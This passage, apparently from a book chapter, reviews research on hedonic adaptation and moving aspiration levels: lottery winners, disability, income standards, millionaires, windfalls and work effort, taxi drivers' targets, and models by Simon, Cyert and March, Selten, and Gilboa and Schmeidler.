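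To test this, Kim and Oswald had questions about ticket spending added to a survey in Singapore. The lottery players in the sample spent an average of 1,687 Singapore dollars a year on tickets and won back 353. Across all 5,626 respondents, winnings had no significant relation to life satisfaction until Kim and Oswald accounted for spending. People with larger winnings were then more satisfied. They call the improvement substantial, but their main equation for life satisfaction implies that people with winnings ten times as large are less than a hundredth of a point more satisfied on a 5-point scale. Because the survey asked about winnings and satisfaction at the same time, it can't show whether the satisfaction would last.

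### Paralysis and other disabilities

Later research on spinal cord injury supports the 1978 study's actual results more than the popular version of them. Diener and colleagues cite several reviews in which injured people were less happy than the general population by a moderate to large margin. Much of this research appeared in rehabilitation journals, and psychologists who wrote about adaptation rarely cited it.

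People recover emotionally to some extent, and can do so quickly. In a 1982 study, people with spinal cord injuries reported strong negative emotions a week after the accident, but two months later happiness was their strongest emotion. This is compatible with a lasting loss, because most people are well above neutral most of the time. Someone whose strongest emotion is happiness can still be far less happy than before the accident. Patients are also often happier than healthy people would have guessed, but Diener and colleagues object to treating this as evidence of adaptation, because it mainly shows that healthy people guess badly.

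Richard Lucas, who co-wrote that article, used two large national panel studies to follow people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction dropped by a moderate to large amount and recovered very little. Among those certified as 100 per cent disabled, it was 1.20 standard deviations below its earlier level. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, that drop would take someone from the middle of the population to roughly the bottom 12 per cent.

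Lucas's results may understate adaptation. Many participants were older adults, and Replication Index notes that for some, the disability was one stage in a decline that ended in death. If someone's health keeps getting worse while her satisfaction stays level, she may be adapting to each loss as the next one arrives. Younger people with a stable injury might recover more.

Comparing people born with a disability to people who acquired one later avoids part of this problem. A 2014 study by Bogart found that people with mobility disabilities from birth were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired them later. How long someone had been disabled mattered less than when the disability began, and people who had acquired one decades earlier were still less satisfied. If standards moved part of the way towards present circumstances each year, those decades should have been enough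 to close the gap.

The chapter's explanation is that people form an idea of a good life while growing up. Someone born with a disability forms that idea around it, while someone injured at 30 has to revise an ideal that assumed she could walk, and she may never finish. Bogart's study compared different people, so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap. But if the explanation is right, some standards hardly change once formed, even when keeping them hurts. The accident victims in the 1978 study, who idealised their past, may have had such standards.

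### Set points that differ and move

A set point is the level of well-being a person tends to return to. Diener and colleagues argued that it is above neutral, varies from person to person and can change.

Part of the variation in well-being seems to be inherited. Identical twins who grow up apart resemble each other in well-being much more than fraternal twins who grow up apart. But a person's well-being is not very stable over long periods. In a German panel, people's life satisfaction scores correlated at 0.51 with their scores two years later and at 0.37 with their scores eight years later. Over 17 years, 24 per cent of respondents moved significantly from where they started, and 9 per cent moved by about two standard deviations or more, which is further than the average fall among Lucas's most disabled participants.

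People may not have a single level of happiness to return to, either. Scollon and Diener tracked satisfaction with work and with marriage in an Australian panel over eight years. Changes in the two had a correlation of 0.48, so changes in one accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in changes in the other. So a man could, in principle, get used to his promotion while his marriage keeps making him happier.

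Averages can make adaptation look more uniform than it is. Suppose half of all newly married people end up one point happier than before and the other half one point less happy. The average returns to its starting level, as if everyone had adapted, even though nobody has. This is why Diener and colleagues stress that people respond differently to the same event.

These revisions fit the data better but make the theory harder to test. A defender can say the person adapted if happiness returns to its old level after an event, or that the set point moved if it doesn't. To rule anything out, the theory would have to predict which events move set points and in whom.

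Comparing countries tests the hedonic treadmill more directly. Diener and colleagues report that a nation's level of wealth strongly predicts its well-being, while the effects of growth are inconsistent from study to study. If people adapted fully to their circumstances, the level would not matter, and only changes in national wealth would affect how a population feels. However, countries differ in many other ways, and people in different countries may not mean the same thing by an 8 on a well-being scale.

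### When the scale moves instead of the feeling

Someone who has lived through a serious accident may not mean the same thing by an 8 as she did before it. Gardner and Oswald include a term for this in their model of what happens when people rate their lives. In a shortened form, it is:

r = h(u) + e

The person's real well-being is u, h is how she turns it into an answer, r, and e is error. If she adapts, u changes, but a change in h, called scale recalibration, can produce exactly the same answers.

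Suppose a woman rates her life out of 10 by comparing it with the best life she can imagine for herself. Her actual well-being is 70 and the best life she can imagine is 100, so she answers 7. After an accident, her well-being falls to 50, but the best life she can imagine falls too, to 75, so she answers 6.7. On her old scale, she would have answered 5. Because her score has dropped by only 0.3, she appears to have adapted almost fully, even though her well-being has fallen by 20. The same thing can happen after a gain. If a lottery win raises her well-being from 70 to 80 and the best life she can imagine from 100 to 114, she answers 7 both times.

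If winners have only changed how they use the rating scale, their new lives are still as pleasant as they were at first, so they have no lost pleasure to replace by pursuing more.

Recalibration could explain why the 1978 winners gave everyday pleasures low ratings. Someone who has won a fortune might reserve the top score for such events and give a good conversation a 3, even though she enjoys it as much as before. Recalibration explains the accident victims' ratings less well. If they had lowered the top of their scales, they should have rated small pleasures higher than other people did.

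Most replies to the objection begin with its direction. Recalibration of this sort shrinks lasting effects. It can't easily create them, so the drops that Lucas found after disability may be too small if anything, and the same goes for the lasting gains in Sweden. The strain questionnaire in Britain is a particularly clear case, because people answer it by comparing themselves with how they usually are. Once a winner's better state has become usual, she should report no change. Gardner and Oswald found an improvement after two years anyway. (The direction can be reversed, however. A man who comes to remember his life before the accident as perfect has stretched his scale upwards, and he may give his present life a lower mark than he would have given it before.)

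Researchers can ask people about the thing that changed as well as about life in general. Replication Index describes an experiment in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay in which randomly chosen families, who were very poor and lived in shacks of cardboard and tin, received prefabricated houses. Their satisfaction with their housing rose substantially and stayed high. Their satisfaction with their quality of life also rose, but this gain had disappeared after about 28 months. If the families had raised their standards for a good house, their satisfaction with their housing should have fallen first.

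The chapter suggests that the families stopped thinking about their houses. When people judge their lives as a whole, they draw on whatever comes to mind, and they rarely think of a roof that doesn't leak. On that account, neither the benefit of the house nor the scale has changed, but answers to the general question don't reflect the benefit. That would be a problem for studies that use general questions to measure adaptation.

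None of these replies answers one form of the objection. People rate their life satisfaction by judging their lives against a standard. If a woman who used to answer 8 now answers 7 because she expects more from life, we could say that she has recalibrated her scale or that her aspiration level has risen, and there may be no difference between the two. This is less of a problem for questions about feelings at a particular moment, so it is unfortunate that the Swedish results for happiness were so inconclusive.

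### How complete adaptation is

People adapt to different events at different rates. Marriage is the clearest case of a gain that fades. Germans reported being happier around the time they married, but on average they soon returned to their earlier level. Replication Index, however, holds that having a partner has lasting benefits. Both claims can be true if much of the benefit comes before the wedding, when a couple is already together.

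Nakazato and Schimmack followed Germans who moved to a better home, from five years before the move to five years after it. The movers' satisfaction with housing stayed above its level in the old home, but their satisfaction with life as a whole hardly changed. Aspirations seem to play some part. In a study by Foye, people who moved to a three-bedroom home were less pleased with the move if they came from a two-bedroom home than if they came from a one-bedroom home. But this could also just mean that a smaller improvement brings a smaller gain in satisfaction.

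People adapt more fully to widowhood than to other losses, but Diener and colleagues report that adaptation took about eight years and was still not quite complete. Divorced people also showed long-lasting changes in satisfaction.

Unemployment is a better test of the moving standard because it often ends. If people got used to being out of work, their satisfaction would recover while they were still unemployed. Their standards would also have fallen, so a new job like the old one should make them happier than they were before they lost it. According to Replication Index, satisfaction instead stays low until people find work and then returns to about its old level. Studies with better controls did not replicate earlier evidence, cited by Diener and colleagues, that losing a job lowers satisfaction even after people return to work. Most of the harm seems to come from lost income.

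Adaptation doesn't depend only on whether a change is a gain or a loss. Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied after a decade, while most widows and widowers largely recovered. The lasting effects may come from changes that keep intruding on daily life, such as a lack of money or an injury that makes every staircase a problem, whereas people soon stop noticing a new house.

Partial adaptation would change the decision of the woman whose raise of 50 came with longer hours that took away 10 each period. If a fifth of the pleasure never fades, the raise brings her 15 in the fourth period instead of 6.25, and never less than 10. The hours then never take away more than the raise brings, so she has good reason to accept it. She also has less reason to chase further raises, because she has less lost pleasure to make up for.

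## How targets and effort change after success

The happiness studies did not measure what people aim for after a gain or how hard they work for it. Psychologists began measuring the targets people set around 1930, using simple laboratory tasks, and economists later asked people how much money they needed. The best evidence on effort comes from people whose income changed through luck and from taxi drivers, who decide every day when to stop working.

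### Goals in the laboratory

In 1944 Kurt Lewin, Tamara Dembo, Leon Festinger and Pauline Sears reviewed the early experiments in a chapter called *Level of Aspiration*. A typical experiment used a task with a score, such as throwing rings over a peg. A participant might land five rings out of ten, announce a goal of seven for the next round, and then land eight. Experimenters recorded the goal discrepancy, which is the new goal minus the last score (here +2), and the attainment discrepancy, which is the new score minus that goal (here +1).

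People usually raised their goals after reaching them and lowered them after falling short. Most also aimed a little above their last score from the start and kept doing so, at least in the Western countries where these experiments took place.

Very high goals can come from failure as well as from success. When Sears tested schoolchildren, those who had done well in class set goals slightly above their scores. Children with a history of failure set less predictable goals, and some aimed far above anything they had achieved.

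To explain how people choose a goal, Lewin and his co-authors proposed that they weigh the pleasure of success against the pain of failure:

attraction of a goal = P × V − (1 − P) × F

P is the chance of success as the person sees it, V is how good success would feel, and F is how bad failure would feel. Succeeding at something hard feels better than succeeding at something easy, and failing at something easy feels worse. Here are some invented numbers for the man with the rings, before and after he has had some practice:

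| Goal | V | F | Chance before | Attraction before | Chance after | Attraction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rings | 2 | 6 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.99 | 1.9 |
| 7 rings | 6 | 3 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| 9 rings | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 5.6 |

He first aims for seven rings and later for nine. V and F haven't changed, so he enjoys landing seven as much as he ever did. He aims higher only because he has learned that he can throw better. Hedonic adaptation would also raise his target, by making seven rings less satisfying, and an experimenter who records only goals and scores can't easily tell which of the two raised it. The difference matters for pursuit because a goal that follows ability should level off when ability does.

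A stated goal can also be partly a forecast or a bet. Sherif (1951) describes an experiment by Chapman and Volkmann, who defined the level of aspiration as an estimate of one's own future performance. They told people what scores literary critics, or workers on a government relief scheme, had supposedly made on the same task, which raised or lowered the scores people aimed for. In *Level of aspiration behaviour in relation to payoffs and costs*, Feather varied how points were awarded. Under one rule, a person who aimed for five and scored eight received eight points, and under another she received only five. People aimed higher, relative to their past scores, under the second rule, which gave no credit for exceeding the goal. They also aimed higher when they still earned points after a failure.

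The general pattern also appears outside games. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* replicated two of the laboratory findings inside a company, where current targets depended on previous targets and on how far performance had exceeded or missed them. Targets do rise after success, but usually in modest steps and partly for reasons unrelated to fading pleasure.

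### The income people call good

Income has no obvious ceiling, unlike the score in a game with ten rings. In 1971, the economist Bernard van Praag developed a way to measure people's standards for income. He asked respondents what household income they would call very bad, bad, insufficient, sufficient, good and very good in their own circumstances. *The Relativity of the Welfare Concept* (van Praag, 1988) gives an example of a typical answer, in which the very good income is more than six times the very bad one.

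People with higher incomes named higher amounts for every label. Leaving out other influences, such as family size, the relationship is:

ln(standard) = β₀ + β₁ ln(income)

β₁ measures how much the income people call good rises with their own income. If it were 0, rich and poor would agree on what a good income is. If it were 1, someone with 10 per cent more income would name amounts 10 per cent higher, and no raise would ever bring her closer to the income she calls good. Van Praag found an average of about 0.6 in his samples. He called this shift in standards "preference drift" and thought it causes frustration, because a raise that looks marvellous in advance seems minor afterwards.

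If the woman whose income rises from 100 to 150 used to call 100 a good income, a ratio of 0.6 means that she would now call about 128 good. Measured in logarithms, her standard has risen 60 per cent as much as her income, so she is still better off relative to it. She could also catch up with a standard that starts well above her income. If she earns 100 and considers 200 good, her income and her standard will meet at 566, and any further raise will take her past it. That is a kind of limit, but reaching it takes more than five times her original income.

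Stutzer found a weaker drift in Switzerland, where people with 10 per cent more income named a "sufficient" income that was 4.2 per cent higher. With a drift of 0.42, the woman would catch up at an income of 330. In a second Swiss survey, people with 10 per cent more income in 1999 said in 2000 that they needed a minimum income that was 4.5 per cent higher.

Both men mainly compared different people at about the same time, so their figures may not show what happens when one person gets a raise. People with expensive tastes may look for well-paid jobs, in which case their high standards would lead to their high incomes. Stutzer also worried that respondents who understate their income might understate what they need, which would make income and needs look more closely related than they are.

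Two of Stutzer's other results suggest further reasons why people's standards are hard to reach. People whose finances had improved seemed to have raised their standards more than people whose finances had worsened had lowered theirs. If so, a person whose income rose and then fell back would end up with a higher standard than she started with. Standards were also higher in richer communities, though this effect was smaller than that of a person's own income. Where average income in the community was 10 per cent higher, people's standards were 1.9 per cent higher. The figure was 2.3 per cent for people who had contact with their neighbours and 1.2 per cent for the others, so the cost of living can't explain the whole effect. But if everyone's income rose by 10 per cent and the effects of own and community income added up, standards would rise by about 6 per cent, which is still less than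 the rise in income.

Higher standards seem to lower life satisfaction nearly as much as higher income raises it. Among people with the same income, those who considered twice as much income "sufficient" were 0.27 points less satisfied with their lives on a 10-point scale. Doubling income while the standard stayed the same was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. Stutzer could not reject the hypothesis that only the ratio of income to the standard matters. However, unhappy people may name higher amounts because they hope money would help. When Stutzer left out the 137 least satisfied respondents to check for this, the effect shrank somewhat but remained.

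### Income and status

If rising standards offset about half of a raise, the gain in satisfaction should also fade by about half. *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel* (Di Tella, Haisken-De New and MacCulloch, 2007) tested this using answers from 7,812 people in western Germany from 1985 to 2000. It estimated how a person's life satisfaction depended on household income that year and in each of the previous four years.

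By their estimates, a lasting 50 per cent increase in income adds 0.09 points to satisfaction at first, on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 0.03 points remain after four years, a loss of about 65 per cent of the gain. They measured status by the prestige of a person's occupation, scored from 1 to 90 using surveys in about sixty countries. A 50 per cent increase in this score adds 0.06 points to satisfaction at first and 0.09 after four years. They found no sign that people get used to a more prestigious job.

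The contrast between income and status is less secure than it looks. When Di Tella and colleagues used three past years instead of four, the share of income's effect on happiness that was lost fell from 65 to 44 per cent, and the remaining effect was clearly different from zero. The statistical evidence that people adapt differently to income and to status was also marginal. Di Tella and Macculloch's later paper, *Happiness Adaptation to Income Beyond Basic Needs*, found adaptation among wealthy Germans and in the richer half of European nations, where it may take more than five years.

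Women, supporters of left-wing parties and employees adapted to higher income, losing most of the satisfaction it brought, while men, supporters of right-wing parties and the self-employed lost little or none. Di Tella and colleagues suggest that self-employed people may be in business for money rather than status. If that is right, people might keep enjoying the gains they care about most and get used to the others. Adaptation would then do the least to restrain the people who most want money. But some of these group differences could be due to chance.

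Falls in income seem to hurt more than rises help, though Di Tella and colleagues treat this result as exploratory. A person on 63,195 marks whose income had just dropped by 2,721, the average fall in the sample, was about as happy as someone on 60,971 marks, over 2,000 marks less.

They also ask why people work so hard to improve their finances if the benefit fades. One answer they cite, similar to the view of Diener and colleagues, is that people expect too much from the next goal. Patients waiting for a kidney transplant expected a larger improvement than recipients later reported, and those who did not get one were better off than they had expected.

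If status brings lasting satisfaction, people have a good reason to pursue it, and they may want money partly as a means to it. But status is at least partly relative, so one person's gain can lower others' positions and give them a reason to respond. Competition could therefore escalate even if each person's wants are modest.

### Millionaires who want to be happier

Few surveys include enough rich people to show whether wants shrink among the very wealthy. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) uses data on 2,026 people in 17 countries, each worth at least $1 million. Respondents rated their happiness from 1 to 10, and those who gave less than a 10 then said how much more wealth would raise their rating by one point. They could choose amounts ranging from 10 per cent more to ten times their current wealth,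 or answer that no increase would change their happiness.

The most common answer, from 37 per cent, was that no increase would make a difference. Another 22 per cent said they would need twice as much, and 18 per cent said they would need 50 per cent more. The answers did not differ significantly with wealth, as one would expect if targets rise in proportion to what people have, so that someone with $1 million wants $2 million and someone with $10 million wants $20 million.

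Respondents named larger amounts when asked how much wealth would bring them to a perfect 10 for happiness. Ten times their current wealth was the most popular answer, at 27 per cent, followed by five times, at 24 per cent. These figures are easy to overinterpret because they exclude the people most likely to feel they had enough wealth. The researchers asked only those who had rated their happiness at 8 or below and had not said that more wealth would make no difference.

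Even the 37 per cent are hard to interpret. Donnelly and colleagues point out that someone who says no increase would change her happiness may be content with what she has, or may think that money can't help. When people do name an amount, they are estimating how much it would take to change their happiness, which doesn't show that they want the money or will pursue it.

The millionaires who named an amount were probably too optimistic about how much happier it would make them. Average happiness ranged only from 7.72 to 8.03 across the four wealth groups, although people in the richest group had at least five times as much money as those in the poorest. Only the group worth more than $10 million was significantly happier than the poorest. Comparing different people can't establish how more money would affect any one of them, but these results give little reason to expect that doubling one's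 wealth would add a full point of happiness.

The small difference at the top is still evidence against complete satiation. Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reports a similar conclusion from Matthew Killingsworth of the Wharton School, who found that millionaires and billionaires were significantly happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. These results fit ordinary diminishing returns, in which each extra million adds some happiness but less than the one before.

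### The price of an ideal life

The strongest evidence against unlimited wants comes from a survey of 7,860 people on six continents, reported in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2022). Respondents imagined their absolutely ideal life and said how much money they would need for it, ignoring how hard it would be to get. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough at the time to make the respondent the richest person in the world.

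In CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the researchers report that fewer than a quarter of participants chose $100 billion and most thought $10 million or less would be enough. Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire* adds that most people in 86 per cent of the countries held this view, and that the typical ideal was as low as $1 million in some of them. Culture explains only some of the variation. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* cites China, where few people had unlimited wants even though its culture is collectivist and accepts inequality, traits the researchers had associated with wanting more.

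Surprisingly, most respondents turned down the largest amount, even though they would have given up nothing by choosing it. Someone who simply prefers more money to less would always take the $100 billion, and she could give away whatever she didn't need.

But people can want a finite amount of money and still never stop pursuing it. Someone who earns $50,000 a year would need 200 years to earn $10 million, so she could strive all her life without ever having enough. The answers also describe what people want now, and that may change as they get richer. If standards drift upwards as van Praag found, a woman who received $10 million might then put the price of an ideal life at $30 million. The minority who chose the maximum may also matter more than you would expect from its size, if such people try harder to get rich.

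Some economists objected that other evidence shows wants to be insatiable, with new ones always replacing those that people have satisfied. They pointed to work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, who used a large American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno reply that the earlier analyses relied on highly selective subsets of the data, and they reanalyse the responses of all 11,865 people. The survey's repeated questions are a better test than a single question about an ideal life, because they can show whether people's wants grow as their incomes do.

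### Working less after a windfall

Work takes time, whereas people can say they want something without giving anything up. Lotteries are useful for studying effort because they make some people richer at random. Suppose a man earns $30,000 a year and wins a prize that pays him another $10,000 a year for life. If he has a fixed target of $30,000 in total income, he will cut his earnings by $10,000. If his target rises by $10,000 too, he will go on earning $30,000, and if the prize gives him a taste for luxury, he may work even more. Under ordinary diminishing returns, he will cut his earnings, but by less than $10,000, because each extra dollar is worth less to him than before while an hour of free time is worth about as much.

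Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s. The state paid its big prizes in yearly instalments over twenty years, so winning resembled a long pay rise. In a 2001 paper, they estimated that winners reduced their earnings by about 11 cents for each dollar of annual prize money. Winners aged 55 to 65 cut back more. A prize of $15,000 a year barely changed how much people worked, while one of $80,000 a year led some to work fewer hours and others to stop working.

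The survey covered only winners who were willing to answer. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and two colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by using official Swedish records. For every 100 kronor that people won, their yearly earnings before tax fell by about 1.1 kronor, so a winner of a million kronor earned roughly 11,000 less each year. They calculated that lifetime earnings fall by 17 per cent of the prize for someone who wins at 20 and by 4 per cent for someone who wins at 60.

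The reduction was immediate and lasting. This is evidence against escalation, because winners whose standards kept rising should have gradually returned to longer hours to pay for them. It also fits the finding that winners of large prizes in Sweden were still more satisfied with their lives a decade later.

Americans may respond more strongly. Mikhail Golosov, Michael Graber and two colleagues matched lottery winners with administrative records and reported in 2024 that an extra dollar of unearned income reduces earnings by about 50 cents. The reductions were larger among households with higher incomes. Part of the gap between 11 and 50 cents may come from the number of years over which the prize is spread. Someone who wins $100,000 and then earns $1,100 less each year gives up 11 cents per dollar if we spread the prize over ten years ($10,000 a year), but about 50 cents if we spread it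 over 45 years (about $2,200 a year).

Inheritances have a similar effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies in which people who inherited large sums became less likely to work. In one, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen found that single people who inherited around $150,000 were about four times as likely to leave the labour force as those who inherited less than $25,000. However, heirs often expect their inheritance, and those with rich parents may differ from others in many ways.

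All these estimates lie between no response and a full dollar drop in earnings for each dollar received, as diminishing returns would predict. They rule out a simple fixed target for most people, but not a target that moves part of the way towards a person's new income, which would also lead people to cut back their work partially.

People learn about their abilities when they succeed, but lottery winners learn nothing about what they can earn. A man who lands eight rings learns that he is better at throwing than he thought, and he aims higher next time. A promotion makes a person richer and may also show her that she could get another, so her effort could rise after a success even if it falls after a windfall of the same size.

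### A thousand dollars a month

Lottery winners are mostly people who chose to gamble, and many prizes come as a lump sum. A trial by the research organisation OpenResearch more closely resembles a raise. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. OpenResearch assigned the larger payments at random.

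Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues published the results on work in 2024. The people who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 to 1.4 hours less a week than the comparison group, and their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 lower. They received $11,400 more a year than the comparison group, so they gave up roughly 13 cents of other income for each extra dollar. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. This again looks like diminishing returns, although people had good reason to keep their jobs because they knew the payments would stop after three years.

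The same team found that the payments greatly reduced stress and made food easier to afford, but only for a short time. Mental health was better only in the first year. The benefits faded even though the payments continued, as the hedonic treadmill predicts.

Adaptation is only one possible explanation. The trial began during the pandemic, when many people's lives were unusually difficult, and later ran through a period of high inflation, which reduced what $1,000 could buy. The result for food is particularly hard to explain by adaptation, because getting used to having enough to eat should not make a person more likely to run out.

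Even if part of the decline was adaptation, it didn't lead these people to make more effort. They worked less than the comparison group on average over the three years. So when a benefit fades, people may end up no happier than before and still not strive for more.

### Taxi drivers and daily targets

Unlike most employees, many taxi drivers can choose their hours each day. In New York, a driver could lease a cab for a shift, keep the fares and go home when he liked. Researchers can therefore use taxi drivers to test whether people stop working once they have earned enough.

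A driver who stops work once he has made $200 goes home earliest on the days when he earns the most per hour. If he earns $20 an hour on a slow day and $25 an hour on a busy day, he works ten hours on the first and eight on the second, making $400 in 18 hours. He would make $405 if he worked nine hours on both days, and $420 if he worked six hours on the slow day and twelve on the busy one.

Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported in 1997 that many New York cab drivers worked towards a daily earnings target. Trip sheets showed that drivers worked shorter hours on days when hourly earnings were higher. For inexperienced drivers in some of the data, a 10 per cent higher wage went with roughly 10 per cent fewer hours, as expected if they stopped at a fixed target. Experienced drivers showed the pattern less. If the finding is right, targets can limit pursuit,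 because these drivers turned down money that was unusually easy to earn.

Measurement error can produce the same pattern, however. Hourly earnings are the day's income divided by the hours worked. If a driver earns $200 in ten hours but his sheet shows only eight, he will seem to have earned $25 an hour instead of $20 and to have stopped early. Camerer and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using what other drivers earned on the same day, but critics thought other problems remained.

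In 2005, Henry Farber, a persistent critic of the idea that taxi drivers work toward an income target, found that whether a driver stopped after a trip depended mainly on how many hours he had already worked. Income so far had little effect. In 2008, Farber allowed for each driver having a target, and concluded that such targets would have to vary so much from day to day that they would explain little. Most shifts also ended before the driver reached his target.

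Farber's 2015 study used records of every taxi trip in New York from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, whether or not they had expected the higher earnings. New drivers who extended their hours less on good days were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed soon learned to extend them more. This evidence suggests that most drivers stop because they are tired, which is ordinary diminishing returns, and that those who do use a strict earnings target tend to give it up or leave.

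Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng thought that Farber had dismissed targets too quickly. In 2011 they argued that drivers have targets for both hours and income, and that these targets depend on what drivers normally expect. A driver who knows that Fridays are busy sets a higher income target for Fridays, so he doesn't go home early just because it is Friday. He would reach that target sooner than usual only if he earned more than he expected.

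In 2021, Neil Thakral and Linh Tô asked whether a driver's target moves during a shift. Two drivers who usually have $150 after six hours might both have $180 tonight, one having made the extra $30 in his first hour and the other in his sixth. If their targets were fixed, they should be equally likely to stop. Thakral and Tô found that recent earnings raise a driver's chance of stopping much more than earlier earnings do. They suggest that the target adjusts to unexpected income after a delay. On this account, the first driver has had five hours to get used to his good start and now expects a better night, while the second is still ahead of his target.

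This could explain why earlier researchers disagreed, since how much income matters depends on when the driver earned it. It also shows that a moving standard affects effort, which the happiness surveys could not show. If his target were fixed, the first driver would go home early with his extra $30. Because his target has risen, he keeps driving, but only for about as long as on an ordinary night, since he gets tired however much he has earned.

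## When a moving aspiration level settles and when it keeps rising

A taxi driver's target can change during a shift, but he still goes home when he gets tired. Without such a limit, whether an aspiration level settles depends on the rule for updating it and on the options the agent can find.

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, suggested that the aspiration level of someone who satisfices rises when she easily finds satisfactory options and falls when she struggles to find them. A woman willing to sell her house for 300,000 will probably hold out for more if five buyers offer that much in the first week, and she will accept less if nobody does in three months. Simon called the principle vague, but it fills a gap in the idea of satisficing. With a fixed standard, dozens of options may be good enough, so that nobody can predict which one she will take, or none may be.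 A standard that adjusts tends to leave at least one option, but only a few.

Simon wanted such a theory because people usually can't compare every option. He estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position in chess allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked for a good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations.

Someone who finds nothing satisfactory can also keep her standard and consider more options. The house seller, for example, could advertise abroad. Simon thought that people differ in how much they lower their standards and how much they widen their search, and he described those who mainly widen their search as more persistent.

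### Firms and their rivals

In 1963, Richard Cyert and James March proposed a rule for how companies set targets. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, restate it as:

A(t) = a₁A(t−1) + a₂P(t−1) + a₃C(t−1), where a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

Suppose a firm sets each new aspiration level as a weighted average of its previous aspiration (weight 0.5), its own performance (0.25) and the performance of comparable firms (0.25). Its aspiration and performance both start at 100, and the comparable firms perform at 120. If the firm never improves, its aspiration rises to 105, then 107.5, and approaches 110, so its shortfall approaches 10. If it improves enough to meet each new aspiration, its aspiration and performance both rise gradually towards 120.

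It then has no reason to go further, because a weighted average can't be larger than the largest number that goes into it. Comparison with others only spreads the best existing result. But if two firms each aim to beat the other by 10 per cent, ten rounds starting from 120 would take the target to 311.

The weights also vary with circumstances. Luo and Shinkle studied the sales targets of American public companies from 2006 to 2016. They found that when setting targets, firms in resource-rich environments gave more weight to their past aspirations and to other firms' results, and less to their own past performance.

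### Several goals at once

Most people and firms want more than one thing, so Simon proposed a separate threshold for each. Someone choosing a job might require a certain salary, a tolerable climate and pleasant work, and accept the first job that meets all three. The economist Reinhard Selten worked out how such thresholds could move.

*Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011) explains a theory in which a decision maker never converts her goals into a common score. She ranks them by urgency and starts with an aspiration level for each. If the combination is feasible, she tries to raise the level of the most urgent goal by one step. If she can't, she tries the next most urgent. When she can't raise any of them, she stops and carries out the plan. If her starting combination is infeasible, she lowers one level at a time until the combination is feasible,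 then tries to raise them.

Suppose a manager starts with a profit of 50 and a market share of 20 per cent, and that profit is more urgent. She raises the profit target to 60, which is feasible, and then to 70, which isn't. So she keeps 60 and raises the market share target to 25 per cent. She then finds she can't raise either target further, and stops. If market share had been more urgent, she might have ended with a profit of 50 and a share of 30 per cent. The theory doesn't rank the two results, because that would require the common score that she lacks.

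The manager maximizes profit only while her market share stays at or above the level she has set. Having several goals therefore keeps her from sacrificing any one of them for the others. It doesn't protect anything she has left off her list, which is the problem Russell described with features that an optimizer's goal leaves unconstrained.

Selten and his colleagues tested the theory by having people run a simulated monopoly for fifty periods. Participants nearly always chose several goals and mostly changed them one at a time, as the theory predicts. In another experiment, participants ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. Those who only chose investments took more and more risk as long as nothing went wrong. Those who also had to set goals, such as the worst default rates they wanted to be able to survive, kept their risk steadier. In Selten's view, setting these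 goals made people realise that they had learned nothing about crises from quiet periods.

### Four rules for a coffee seller

A woman sells coffee from a cart. She can park at any of four sites, which bring in 80, 100, 130 and 150 a day, but she knows only the one that brings in 100. She tries another site only when her takings fall short of her aspiration level.

Suppose first that her aspiration moves halfway towards her past takings each day. If she takes in 100 a day and her aspiration starts at 80, it rises to 90, 95 and 97.5, but never passes 100. Her takings always meet it, so she never looks elsewhere. If it had started at 120, she would have left after the first day, but if the next site had brought in 130, she would have settled there without discovering the best one.

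Now suppose she always sets her aspiration 10 per cent above her last takings. If she exactly meets each new target, her aspiration rises from 100 to about 259 after ten successes and to almost 12,000 after fifty. But she has only four sites, and none ever brings in 10 per cent more than it did the day before, so she soon becomes dissatisfied wherever she parks. If she cycles through the sites from worst to best, leaving each one as soon as it disappoints her, she will average 120 a day. She would earn 150 a day if she stayed at the best site, so in this case an aspiration she can't keep meeting makes her move more and earn less.

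A third possibility, close to Simon's principle, is that she raises her aspiration by 10 per cent after a day that meets it and lowers it by 10 per cent after a day that doesn't. Suppose she has discovered all four sites and parks at the best one. Her aspiration climbs from 100 to 161, which is more than she can earn, then falls to 145 and afterwards stays between 135 and 165. She is dissatisfied on slightly less than half of all days.

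Her aspiration level might fall more slowly than it rises, as Stutzer's Swiss data suggested. If she lowers it by only 2 per cent after a bad day, she will be dissatisfied more often, on more than four days in five, but her aspiration still won't go above 165.

Under the fourth rule, her aspiration moves on most days towards the best average takings she has had at any site, but now and then she sets it a little above that average. A single rise to 105 makes her dissatisfied with 100, so she tries a new site. If she settles at 130, she will search again after the next rise, and she will eventually find the site that brings in 150.

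### Why occasional ambition finds the best option

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) proved in *Case-Based Optimization* that the fourth rule works even when payoffs vary by chance. They assume the agent has a finite number of options and doesn't know how good any of them is. Each option has a fixed payoff distribution with a finite mean and variance, and each time the agent chooses that option, the payoff is drawn from this distribution independently of what happened before.

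The agent gives each option a score and chooses the option with the highest:

score = n × (average payoff − aspiration level)

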